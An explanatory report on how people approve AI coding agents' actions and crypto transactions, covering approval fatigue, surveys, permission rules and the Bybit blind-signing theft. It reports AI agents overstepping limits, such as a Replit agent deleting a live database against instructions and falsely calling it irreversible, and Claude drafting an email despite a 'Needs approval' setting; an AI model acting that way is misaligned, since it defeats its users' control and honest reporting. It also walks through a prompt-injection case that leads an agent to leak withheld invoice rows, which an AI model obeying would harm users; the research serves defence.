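Accounts published by users and security researchers show what goes wrong when people do have something to lose. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, covering February 2024 to March 2026. (Running an agent without approvals is widely known as "YOLO mode", from "you only live once".) Of the 290 reports, 205 were issues filed on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. Harm was confirmed in 158 reports, another 49 demonstrated an attack, and the remaining 83 described a flaw without demonstrating any harm.

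Of the incidents and attacks where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. In cases where it was known whether users had noticed the harm, most noticed immediately, but in 10% they found out only later and in another 8% they stayed unaware. Users in these two groups couldn't learn from a bad approval at the time because they didn't know they had made one.

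Zhong and colleagues traced causes to the model, the software that runs it and the user's review, often more than one in the same report. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, or 36%. Automatic approval was a factor in 80, typically because the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking. In 31, a prompt appeared but gave the user too little information, for example by showing only `python3 setup.py` and not the code in that file. Some reports involved both problems, so the two counts total more than 105.

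Every tester in Anthropic's experiment received a prompt, so the experiment couldn't have detected the more common of these problems, which is automatic approval. In those cases users see no prompt, so their ability to spot danger makes no difference.

A catch rate calculated from these reports would be unreliable. People rarely file a report after refusing a dangerous command, because no harm was done. The reports also don't show how many people approve everything automatically without coming to harm. Automatic approval may be prominent in the reports because it is especially dangerous, very common, or both.

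The labels also involve some judgement. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290, reviewed its work and refined their definitions. They conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to always allow. This is plausible and fits the causes described in the previous section, but the reports can't show whether the same users would have kept reading if the prompts had been fewer or better.

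### What developers say they do

Surveys cover ordinary approvals that never lead to an incident. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called it "exhausting" to check and approve each request by hand, and another said there was no way to go through them all.

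People said they paid more attention to riskier requests. 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. If they do, they could catch a decent share of obvious dangers even if their average scrutiny is low. But a person has to look at a request to notice that it's unusual, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they received.

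People probably overstated their care in these answers. In another part of the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, many more than the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully. People may overestimate their care because they don't notice when their attention drops. In a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants could describe having paid less attention but often didn't notice it at the time. Salerno and colleagues also recruited through professional contacts and social media, so they may have reached people with unusually strong views about permissions.

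*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools.

Developers who were careful about code weren't reliably careful about actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers have an obvious reason to review code, since they have to work with it afterwards, but a command that sends a password to a stranger may leave no trace in the code.

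Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use could otherwise have explained it, since heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly. Developers working on safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure people or disrupt operations, also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven kinds of action.

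The survey can't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless, because it took place at a single point in time and can't establish which came first. Some developers may also have shifted their attention from the prompts to the agent's output, since 57% said they watch the output and intervene when necessary, and 34% said their reasons for intervening included a risky or destructive command. So people do stop some dangerous actions, but not always at the approval prompt. Still, the results give little support to the idea that telling developers about the risks would be enough to make them read prompts.

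Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving without close review isn't always a mistake, because many requests are familiar and harmless. Their survey measures a habit and, like the practitioner study, can't show how often that habit lets a dangerous request through. Data quality was also a problem. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast responses and five submissions from self-identified bots or language models.

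Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of code changes, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Approval prompts often don't provide this. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had approved an action, but the agent did something different from what the practitioner expected.

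## What a prompt leaves out and how far an approval reaches

Someone can read an approval prompt carefully and still not know what they are agreeing to. The prompt may leave out details that matter, or the approval may keep permitting actions long after the person has forgotten giving it.

### A command and what it does

A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows the description "Run the test suite" and the command `npm test`. In a JavaScript project, that command runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under the name "test". This is usually a set of automated tests, but it could be anything, and the prompt doesn't display it. The user is therefore approving the current contents of a file that they may never have opened and that the agent may have recently edited. The command `python3 setup.py`, from the damage reports that Zhong and colleagues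 collected, also doesn't show what the script will do.

The script also runs with the user's permissions. GitHub warns users of its command-line agent that a shell command can do anything their account can do, including deleting files, pushing code and making network requests. Approving `npm test` therefore puts almost no limit on what the script can do.

Printing the script in the prompt would help, but scripts call other scripts, and many of them download code as they run. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, examined 2,660 public code repositories containing set-ups for coding agents. Of these, 1,063 connected the agent to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. In 24.5% of those, the configuration named at least one software package without fixing its version, so the same line can fetch different code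 on different days. A user who inspected the package on Monday can't be sure what will run on Friday. (The researchers counted lines in configuration files and didn't measure whether any of them led to harm.)

People tend to check the parts of a prompt that are easy to read. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they check the file a request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. Names and titles can reveal very little about what an action will do. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises users to review a tool's actual inputs, not only the agent's explanation, and to compare paths, accounts and web addresses with the task they requested. That's good advice, but the input `npm test` doesn't show what code the command will run.

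Users seem to sense that prompts leave something out. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood what their agents do, but 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were doing what they claimed. Almost half of the 18 interviewees said they understood their agents only partly or not at all. One said that when an agent hands work to sub-agents, you can't really tell what the sub-agents are doing or what instructions they are following. The problem was even worse with cryptocurrency wallets, which asked people to approve transactions they had no way to read.

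### Permitted steps, forbidden result

Sometimes the missing information is in what the agent did earlier, not in the command or anything it runs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing a prompt injection, which causes it to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

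Everything in that request looks right. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is the correct recipient, and `report.csv` is an ordinary name for a file of totals. The user approves, and the auditor receives the rows the user wanted to withhold.

Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action that is permitted on its own completes a workflow that the user has forbidden. They contrast it with a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, which a reviewer can recognise from the request alone. Highlighting the recipient would help with a local violation but not with the invoices, because their recipient is correct. The failure also does not require an attacker. If the agent had misunderstood the task and put the raw rows in the file, the user would have received the same prompt.

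To catch the problem, a reviewer needs to know where the file came from. The researchers' system, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, keeps a record of this. A recorder that the agent can't alter logs each action with its actual inputs and effects, and ignores the agent's own account of what it did. Whenever the agent creates a file, the system also records the file's ancestry:

ancestry of the new file ⊇ ancestry of input 1 ∪ ancestry of input 2 ∪ …

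A new file inherits the recorded origins of every input used to make it. The rule is deliberately cautious, so it keeps an input's origins on record even if the agent copied nothing from that input.

When the agent asks to send `report.csv`, the system follows the links back to the raw invoice rows. It combines this history with the pending action to work out that a file built from raw rows would go to the auditor. It then compares that effect with the user's original restriction.

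The system can't decide from a file's ancestry alone, though, because a legitimate file of totals is also derived from the raw rows. It has to consider how the agent derived the file. In the example, the log shows that the agent selected raw rows, but the derivation may be much harder to establish when the agent processes data with a long script of its own.

The system then reaches one of three verdicts:

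- Unknown, if the record is incomplete for this action.
- Violation, if the effect would break the user's restriction.
- Allowed, in all other cases.

The system checks for completeness first so that it doesn't treat missing evidence as permission. If invoice rows pass through a tool that the recorder can't observe and end up in a new file, that file has no recorded link to the invoices. Without the check, the system would find no violation and allow the transfer, and a less complete record would make more actions look safe. Many such files are harmless, though, so treating every gap as a violation would produce false alarms, which people learn to disregard. A separate "unknown" result lets a reviewer see that evidence is missing and decide whether to investigate.

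In a test without human reviewers, Hossain and colleagues ran the system on 120 actions that broke a user's restriction. It flagged 107, returned "unknown" for 6 and wrongly allowed 7. On 120 harmless actions, it raised 5 false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. When it used the links between files, the system flagged 69 of 80 cumulative violations. It flagged 48 without those links and 16 without any memory of the earlier steps.

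The system also depends on a good record. When the researchers removed part of the record, the system flagged 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every "unknown" reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%. These results come from scripted variations on 24 attack templates, so the cases are much less varied than their number suggests.

### Four versions of the same request

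Hossain and colleagues tested whether knowing where a file came from changes what people approve. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions about an agent's proposed actions, for 960 in total. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement. Half of the proposed actions were malicious.

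| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The action with its exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The exact inputs, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
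| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the fourth interface quotes the user's restriction at the top. Just above the buttons, it shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the proposed action would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries that support this information. The interface doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the restriction.

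People using the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though half of the requests they saw were unsafe. The same approval rate would be much less concerning in ordinary use, where reviewers have good reason to expect a harmless request. They approved far more of the harmless requests, so they weren't answering at random, but they often lacked the information to tell the two apart.

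Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Adding the exact inputs reduced unsafe approvals by about 12 percentage points, and decisions took 7 seconds longer. Adding both the restriction and the log reduced unsafe approvals by another 11 points, and decisions took a further 15 seconds. Reorganising the same facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by another 8 points, and people decided about 5 seconds faster.

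That last reduction is uncertain. After adjusting for the kind of task, its length and the order of the decisions, Hossain and colleagues put it at 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The consequence statement might help a great deal or not at all. For violations that depended on several intermediate steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and the same number with the statement. A single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of files.

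The analysis was exploratory, as the researchers hadn't registered a plan for it in advance. A bigger problem for applying the percentages elsewhere is that half the requests were malicious. Unsafe requests are probably much rarer in ordinary use, so real users might miss more of them with any of these interfaces, as in the baggage-screening experiments. But the volunteers had nothing to lose, and people protecting their own data might be more careful. The consequence statements in the study were also always correct. In real use, the system would miss some violations, and a confident but incomplete statement might persuade people to approve them.

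The better prompts also take longer to answer. At the median response times, answering 100 prompts a day would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence-based interface. The actual totals are probably higher, because a few very slow decisions would raise the average above the median. If all 100 requests were harmless, people would also wrongly refuse about 14 with the consequence-based interface, compared with 8 with the short description.

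Whether that is worthwhile depends on the possible loss. The consequence-based interface takes 16.9 seconds longer per prompt. If a wrongful refusal wastes 60 seconds, as in the earlier examples, the additional refusals add about 3.5 seconds per prompt, for a total cost of 20.4 seconds. In return, people approve 30.8 percentage points fewer unsafe requests. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the interface pays for itself when

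L > 20.4 seconds ÷ (0.308 × 0.0001)

or when the average loss L from a wrong approval exceeds about 184 hours. By this estimate, the additional detail isn't worth the time for a mistake that takes 40 hours to repair, but it's easily worth it for one that costs 4,000. A person might reasonably spend half a minute on a request to send confidential data, but few people will spend that long on every routine command. They are more likely to tell the system to stop asking.

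### How far one "yes" goes

An approval can cover more than the action on the screen and last longer than the task. In Microsoft's VS Code, a widely used code editor, users can approve a terminal command once, so that the next request brings a new prompt, or give a lasting approval. A lasting approval can cover that exact command, every command that starts with the same words, or all terminal commands. It can apply for the current session, for the project or for all future sessions. A user who approves all terminal commands for all future sessions never again receives an ordinary prompt for one.

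According to Anthropic, a "don't ask again" approval in Claude Code lasts until the session ends for file edits, but permanently within the project for shell commands. The more powerful kind of action therefore gets the longer approval, although it covers only commands that match the saved rule.

That rule can be broader than the command the user has read. The "don't ask again" option on the prompt for `npm test` covers `npm test *`, where the asterisk stands for any further text. Claude Code offers to save a rule only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow, and if a user approves several commands joined together, it saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval. But the rule matches the text of a command, not its effects, so `npm test` will still match if someone later changes the project's test script.

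Even an approval limited to the current session can last longer than people expect. Microsoft warns that closing the window doesn't withdraw the approval, and that it can still apply when the user resumes the session.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found similar behaviour in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. New sessions started without the earlier permissions, but reopened sessions kept theirs. As far as the researchers could determine, users could permanently withdraw access to a folder only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app. Anthropic may have changed this since.

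The same tests showed that a setting's name can be misleading. Michael and Roesner set an email tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The user could prevent this only by blocking the tool completely.

Research prototypes aren't much better at letting people change their minds. Of 21 proposed permission systems Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later. Another two updated their policies from users' individual decisions but gave users no way to prevent or reverse those updates.

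Learning from past approvals is risky because people sometimes approve things they don't want. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect tiredness, habit or a deadline, so it shouldn't count as evidence of a stable preference. One of their interviewees worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests became familiar. A system that treated the answers of Anthropic's testers as preferences would learn to approve dangerous commands.

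A broad permission also lets an agent do more than the user asked. One interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The agent stayed within its permissions, which covered the whole workspace and didn't record the task the access was meant for.

Refusals can be just as unclear. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex while debugging. After a while, the agent stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. It is often right for an agent to look for another way to finish the task, for instance one that doesn't need a sensitive file. But Salerno and colleagues point out that a person who refuses access to a password file may mean only that file, or may mean that the agent should do nothing that requires the password. A plain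 "No" doesn't show which the person meant. Claude Code lets users attach a reason to a refusal and passes that reason to the agent before the agent continues.

### The permissions people have already given

Anthropic's figures suggest that very broad approvals are common. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had a standing rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had rules that were effectively equivalent. For example, the rule `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent run any Python program, and a Python program can start almost any other command. The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

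Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they refer to all active users, nearly everyone with a rule had given the agent a way to run anything. If they refer only to users with rules, just under half of that group had done so, or about 24% of all active users. Either share is high, and these users may not realize how much they have allowed, because they still get prompts for commands that don't match their rules.

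The problem is more obvious in the quarter of interactive sessions that began with permission checks off, because the user had made one decision in advance about nearly everything the agent might do.

Kapner and colleagues found far fewer broad permissions in public repositories. Only 67 of their 2,660 set-ups (2.5%) had settings that allowed unrestricted shell commands or broad use of a program that can run other code. Even among the 533 set-ups with settings files or hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in an agent's work), the share was 12.6%. The two studies' figures could both be right, because they counted different things and people can keep rules in personal settings that they never publish. Individual users may create most of the broad permissions for themselves, in which case checking a project's shared files would miss them.

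It's also easy to misjudge what a rule allows. Kapner and colleagues initially counted rules for `find`, a command that searches for files, as broad permissions because `find` can also run other programs. But Claude Code still requires approval for those uses. The error was in both their scanner and the separate program they wrote to check it, and correcting it removed 62 findings. Users can just as easily make the opposite mistake and think a rule is narrower than it is.

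Rules that refuse a command can mislead people too. Anthropic explains that a rule blocks a command as the agent usually writes it, but may not match the same program invoked another way. Someone who has blocked a command may therefore wrongly believe they have blocked its effect. Standing rules can still protect people, but how well depends on what they cover and what else limits the agent.

### Tying an approval to one action

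In July 2025, an agent on Replit, an online coding platform, erased a live database during a project for the software community SaaStr. The user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a computer science lecture, points out that this freeze was only an instruction, while the agent had working credentials for the live database. The lost data included records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The agent claimed the deletion was irreversible, but restoring the data worked. Nobody had seen the exact change before the agent ran it.

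The lecture's answer is to make people approve an exact action instead of a goal. It works as follows:

1. The agent prepares the action without carrying it out. It lists the targets, values, timing and any conditions that must hold.
2. The system calculates a digest of that description, a short code that changes if any part of the description changes.
3. A person reviews the description. Their approval records the digest, their identity and an expiry time, which is 15 minutes later in the lecture's example. It also contains a random code that the system will accept only once.
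4. Immediately before the action, the system checks that the digest still matches, the approval hasn't expired and nobody has used it already. It also checks that the conditions still hold.
5. If any check fails, the system stops and prepares a new request.

One of the lecture's examples is a make-up quiz for a single student. The description contains the student's number, the opening and closing times, and a digest of the questions. It also requires that the quiz is still unpublished and has no attempts. If someone edits a question after the teacher approves, the digest no longer matches and the system refuses to publish the quiz. The system also refuses if the agent adds another student. The teacher may be happy with either change, but has to approve it first.

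The final check matters because circumstances can change while a request waits for an answer. For example, a colleague might add work to a branch after a user approves its deletion. The same command would then destroy work the user had never considered. Claude Code makes a narrower check of this kind for files. When one of its tools opens an approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the location the permission check approved, according to Anthropic.

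Binding an approval to an action ensures that the system runs what the person approved, but not that the person understood it. In the invoice example, the user could approve the exact contents of `report.csv`, identified by a digest, and the system would send the raw rows. An approval bound only to the words `npm test` doesn't cover the contents of the test script. To cover them, the digest would have to include the script and everything it loads. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) found that, in tests with Claude Code, binding approvals to a particular agent and session stopped their reuse elsewhere but didn't prevent approved commands from having side effects the user hadn't seen.

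Exact, short-lived approvals also mean more prompts, because every change requires a new approval. Requiring them for every file edit would make approval fatigue worse. UT Austin therefore recommends letting agents read files and make easily reversible local changes automatically, and requiring exact approval for consequential external actions such as sending emails, publishing grades and deploying software. For destructive actions such as deleting data, it recommends approval from two people or a tightly controlled emergency procedure. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should not treat silence as permission.

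## Blind signing in hardware wallets

Cryptocurrency owners approve transactions much as users of AI agents approve actions, by looking at a short message and pressing a button. The message often doesn't show in readable form what the transaction will do. Wallet makers call approving such a transaction blind signing.

Wallets already bind each approval to one exact action, as UT Austin's lecture recommends for agents. Even so, thieves used genuine approvals to take about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025.

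### Keys, signatures and contracts

A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Ethereum, the blockchain in the cases below, has its own currency, ether (ETH), and supports many other tokens that people trade.

Each owner has a pair of linked numbers. Other people use the public key, or an address derived from it, to send the owner money. The private key lets whoever holds it spend that money. To approve a transaction, the owner's wallet combines the private key with a digest of the transaction, the same kind of short code that UT Austin uses to identify an approved action:

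signature = Sign(private key, digest of the transaction)

The network uses the public key to check that the signature came from the matching private key and belongs to this exact transaction. If someone changes the amount or the recipient after the owner signs, the check fails. A valid signature therefore proves that the private key was used to sign the transaction, but not that the owner understood it.

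A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. It can hold money and release it according to its own rules, and people use it by sending transactions that call its functions. Trading services, lending services and shared company accounts can all run on smart contracts.

A wallet stores a private key and uses it to sign transactions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, distinguish software wallets, which run on a phone or computer, from hardware wallets, which store keys offline on a separate device. A typical hardware wallet has a small screen and buttons. Malware on the owner's computer can't copy the key, but it can send the device a transaction to sign. The device's screen may then be the only place the owner can see what the transaction really contains.

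### Where the meaning gets lost

Suppose an owner wants to exchange 1,000 USDC, a token worth about a dollar each, for ether on a trading website. The approval works like this:

1. The website prepares a transaction that names a smart contract, one of its functions and the inputs to that function.
2. The owner's wallet software passes the transaction to the hardware wallet.
3. The device displays as much of the transaction as it can interpret, and the owner presses a button.
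4. The device computes the signature, and the software sends the signed transaction to the network.
5. The network checks the signature and executes the transaction. Nobody can cancel it afterwards.

The first step removes the readable meaning, because smart contracts work without words. The website replaces the function's name with the first four bytes of a hash, so the standard function for sending tokens, `transfer(address,uint256)`, becomes `a9059cbb`. The 1,000 USDC becomes the integer 1000000000, because the token is counted in millionths. An address is a string of 40 letters and digits.

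To turn this back into a sentence, the wallet must identify which function the four bytes represent, which input is an amount and how many decimal places the token uses. Otherwise, it can show only the raw data or a code that stands for it.

An owner can also sign a message instead of a transaction. Signing has no immediate effect and costs no fee, but someone else can submit the signed message later. Websites use such messages to log people in, but a message can also authorise spending, and the owner may be unable to tell from the screen what it will permit.

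Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users. Of these, 78% said they check the amount and 71% the recipient, but few examined details such as the expiry time. In a second study, 30 people looked at simulated requests, and 43.3% were willing to sign one from a suspicious contract, the same share as for an ordinary spending request. They knew they were judging requests and had only eight to consider, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. The screens probably showed too little information for them to tell the two apart.

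### The Bybit theft

Bybit kept a large amount of ether in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and regularly moved some of it to an internet-connected hot wallet for everyday use. The cold wallet was a smart contract from a provider called Safe and required at least three signatures. On 21 February 2025, chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives had to approve what looked like a routine transfer, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer.

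Attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the web page where Bybit's signers reviewed transactions. According to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*, the security firm Sygnia traced the theft to Safe's systems and found no breach of Bybit's, and Safe confirmed the findings.

CertiK, another security firm, reports Zhou's account that all the signers saw the correct address and transaction data on a page at Safe's real web address. The page then sent a different request to their hardware wallets. Zhou said he didn't check the data on his device before signing. In *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, published in Communications of the ACM, Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, similarly said the signers approved without verifying the full details on the device.

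*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) recreates the request on other wallets. The images show roughly what the signers would have seen if they had looked, but they are not from Bybit's devices. The genuine and altered versions had the same layout and listed the same fields. In the altered one, the destination was different, the amount of ether was zero and a field called "operation" had changed from 0 to 1. The "data" field was a long string that nobody could read by eye.

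The change from 0 to 1 was the most dangerous. With a 0, the wallet makes an ordinary payment or calls another contract, but with a 1 it runs another contract's code as its own. A signer who knew this might still have approved, because in January Bybit had signed a legitimate request with a 1.

The signatures allowed the attackers to change the wallet's rules as well as make a transfer. As Curvegrid (2025) explains, a Safe wallet consists of two contracts. One belongs to the customer and keeps its own records, and the other contains the rules that all customers share. Bybit's contract stored the address of the shared contract. The attackers' code replaced this address with the address of a contract they controlled, so the requirement for three signatures no longer applied and they could empty the wallet without further approval.

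Rivas and colleagues put the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ETH. Bybit (2025) put it at more than $1.5 billion in its first public statement, and the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) gives about the same amount. Zhou learned of the theft half an hour after signing, when his chief financial officer called. Investigators had recovered or frozen $40 million, less than 3% of the total, when *Communications of the ACM* published its account.

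Accounts of the theft differ on how much responsibility the signers bear. A later Bybit statement emphasised that the attackers had totally deceived them, while Rivas and colleagues criticised them for trusting the web page and signing blind. Both views are fair, because rereading the page would not have revealed that it was false, but checking the destination and amount required no programming knowledge. Comparing those fields with the page would have exposed the fraud if the devices displayed them. If the devices displayed only a code, the signers would have needed another tool to interpret it.

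Checking would have been worth the time. Suppose only one request in a million is fraudulent and inspecting the device exposes one fraud in ten. With $1.46 billion at stake, each inspection is then worth about $146 by the formula from earlier in the report. Both rates are invented, but they would have to be much lower before a few minutes of an executive's time cost more than the inspection saved.

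### Three signers, one false picture

A company requires several signatures so that one person's mistake or dishonesty isn't enough to lose the money. Let q be the chance that one signer notices a bad transaction. If one refusal is enough to stop it and n signers check independently, the chance that somebody catches it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each signer independently has a probability q of catching a bad transaction, three signers together catch 87.5% of bad transactions when q is 50%, but only about 6% when q is 2%. If all the signers look only at the same falsified page, q is zero and adding signers doesn't help.

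Bybit's signers were close to this last case. The altered page restored the original details after obtaining a signature, so Rivas and colleagues infer that the remaining signers also saw the intended transfer. Each signer could have made an independent check on a separate device, but Zhou and apparently the others didn't. Their colleagues' earlier signatures may also have reassured them, though no published account establishes this.

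The requirement for three signatures still protected Bybit from other dangers, such as the theft of one executive's key. To protect against a false display as well, at least one signer needs to check the transaction by another means. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that checks transactions against company policy. They also argue that Bybit should have used a simpler contract that could only send ether and tokens. Such a contract could have displayed readable requests and would have had no function for running other people's code.

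Charles Guillemet of Ledger, a hardware wallet maker, told the New York Times that Safe's product is better suited to hobbyists than to exchanges. Ledger sells a competing system for companies, so he isn't neutral, but Rivas and colleagues reached a similar view about the product's complexity. Safe replied that it had added security features and that some of the industry's largest organisations rely on its products.

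### Open-ended allowances

Owners can also sign away money without anyone falsifying the screen. Most tokens on Ethereum follow the ERC-20 standard, which lets an owner authorise someone else to spend their tokens. To sell USDC on a trading service, for example, the owner first signs an approval that names the service's contract as the spender and sets a limit, which the token's contract records as an allowance. The owner then signs the trade, and the service collects the tokens.

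Any unused allowance remains after the trade. At any later time, the spender can take up to

amount at risk = min(remaining allowance, owner's balance)

If the owner sets an allowance of 1,000 USDC and the trade uses all of it, the spender can take nothing more. Without a limit, the spender can still take any USDC the owner holds after the trade. That includes 50,000 USDC the owner receives a year later, and the spender can take it without triggering a new prompt.

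Unlimited allowances are popular because every new approval costs a network fee. Wang and colleagues counted 25.4 million approvals up to July 2021 and found that 60% were unlimited. All 22 applications they examined requested unlimited allowances. Of 31 application and wallet interfaces, only three explained how allowances work and five let users change the amount, so it's hard to call the resulting approvals informed consent. Only 0.2% of the user behaviours they identified followed what they consider good practice, approving tokens as needed and spending them promptly.

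According to Wang and colleagues, four thefts between October 2020 and January 2022 cost owners about $180 million. In the Badger theft, which accounted for $120 million, attackers altered the service's website so that visitors granted allowances to the wrong address. Thieves took $44.5 million through Multichain and $15 million through Furucombo, both honest services, by exploiting faults in their contracts to spend allowances that users had granted. These figures are several years old and cover only known incidents, so they don't measure current losses from such thefts.

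A Furucombo customer could have read and understood the request and sensibly decided to trust the service. The danger came from how long the permission lasted. Claude Code's standing rules for shell commands have the same weakness. Token owners can withdraw an allowance by setting it to zero, but that requires another transaction and fee.

### Making transactions readable

Clear signing means showing a transaction's effect in readable form on the device before the owner approves it. Ethereum developers have worked toward it in stages.

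The EIP-712 standard lets an application request a signature on a structured message with named fields, such as a spender, an amount and a deadline, where earlier methods could present an undivided block of text or bytes. The named fields help, but many wallets display them much as a programmer would write them. EIP-712 also provides no way to explain an instruction nested inside another. Rivas and colleagues point out that in Bybit's case, a compatible wallet could label the "data" field but could not detect the further command inside it.

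ERC-7730 adds a separate description of what a contract's functions and inputs mean. Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* gives the example of sending a token. The description labels the function "Send". It identifies one input as an amount of that token and the other as an address that may have a name. The wallet applies these labels to the values in the transaction and shows that the owner is sending 1 USDT to vitalik.eth. For a trade, the Ethereum tutorial *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730* gives "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH" as the sentence a user might see. (WETH is a form of ether that follows the ERC-20 standard.)

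The description supplies the words, but the numbers and addresses come from the transaction being signed. A falsified website therefore can't make the device show the wrong amount, as long as the description is accurate and the device itself applies it. Ledger introduced clear signing in 2023 and stresses that it never changes the transaction.

Bruikman (2026) announced in *Clear Signing* on 12 May that the Ethereum Foundation would look after a public registry of these descriptions, which Ledger had previously hosted. Anyone can contribute a description, although the Foundation encourages developers to describe their own contracts. Independent reviewers can vouch for a description's accuracy using a companion standard, which Unchained identifies as ERC-8176. Each wallet maker then decides which reviewers to trust.

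It is unclear how widely wallets use these descriptions. The announcement lists teams from Ledger, Trezor, MetaMask and other companies as contributors, but doesn't say how many wallets display the descriptions or how many contracts have one. Coin Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Launches “Clear Signing” Standard to Replace Unreadable Transaction Approvals* reports that there is no mandatory timetable for adoption. Users still sign blind when their wallet doesn't recognise a contract.

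Transaction simulation is another way to show a transaction's effect. A service runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state and reports what would change, for example that 1,000 USDC would leave the wallet. This can expose a contract that behaves differently from its description. But the real transaction may have a different result if the blockchain's state changes before it runs.

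Simulation can also miss the dangerous part of a transaction if it lists only changes in the owner's balance. The transaction that Bybit's executives signed replaced one stored address and moved no ether. The thieves took the money in later transactions. Granting an unlimited allowance doesn't move any tokens either. For these requests, the simulation also has to report changes in control and permissions.

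### How much readable requests help

Qin and Duan tested a clearer display with 128 people who had used cryptocurrency wallets. Half saw an imitation of MetaMask, a popular software wallet. The others saw the same screen with a plain-language summary, highlighted details and a colour-coded risk level. Participants decided whether to sign each of six requests.

| Request | Risk | Signed with the ordinary display | Signed with the clearer display |
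|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organisation | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Transfer or swap tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Grant an unlimited allowance | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Phishing request | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

People with the clearer display signed fewer of the high-risk requests and more of the low-risk ones, so the display didn't simply make them more reluctant to sign. They also signed fewer token transfers, which could be a drawback if many who refused would have wanted the transfer in real life. The paper gives two different average times for the ordinary display, but by either figure the clearer one added less than seven seconds per request.

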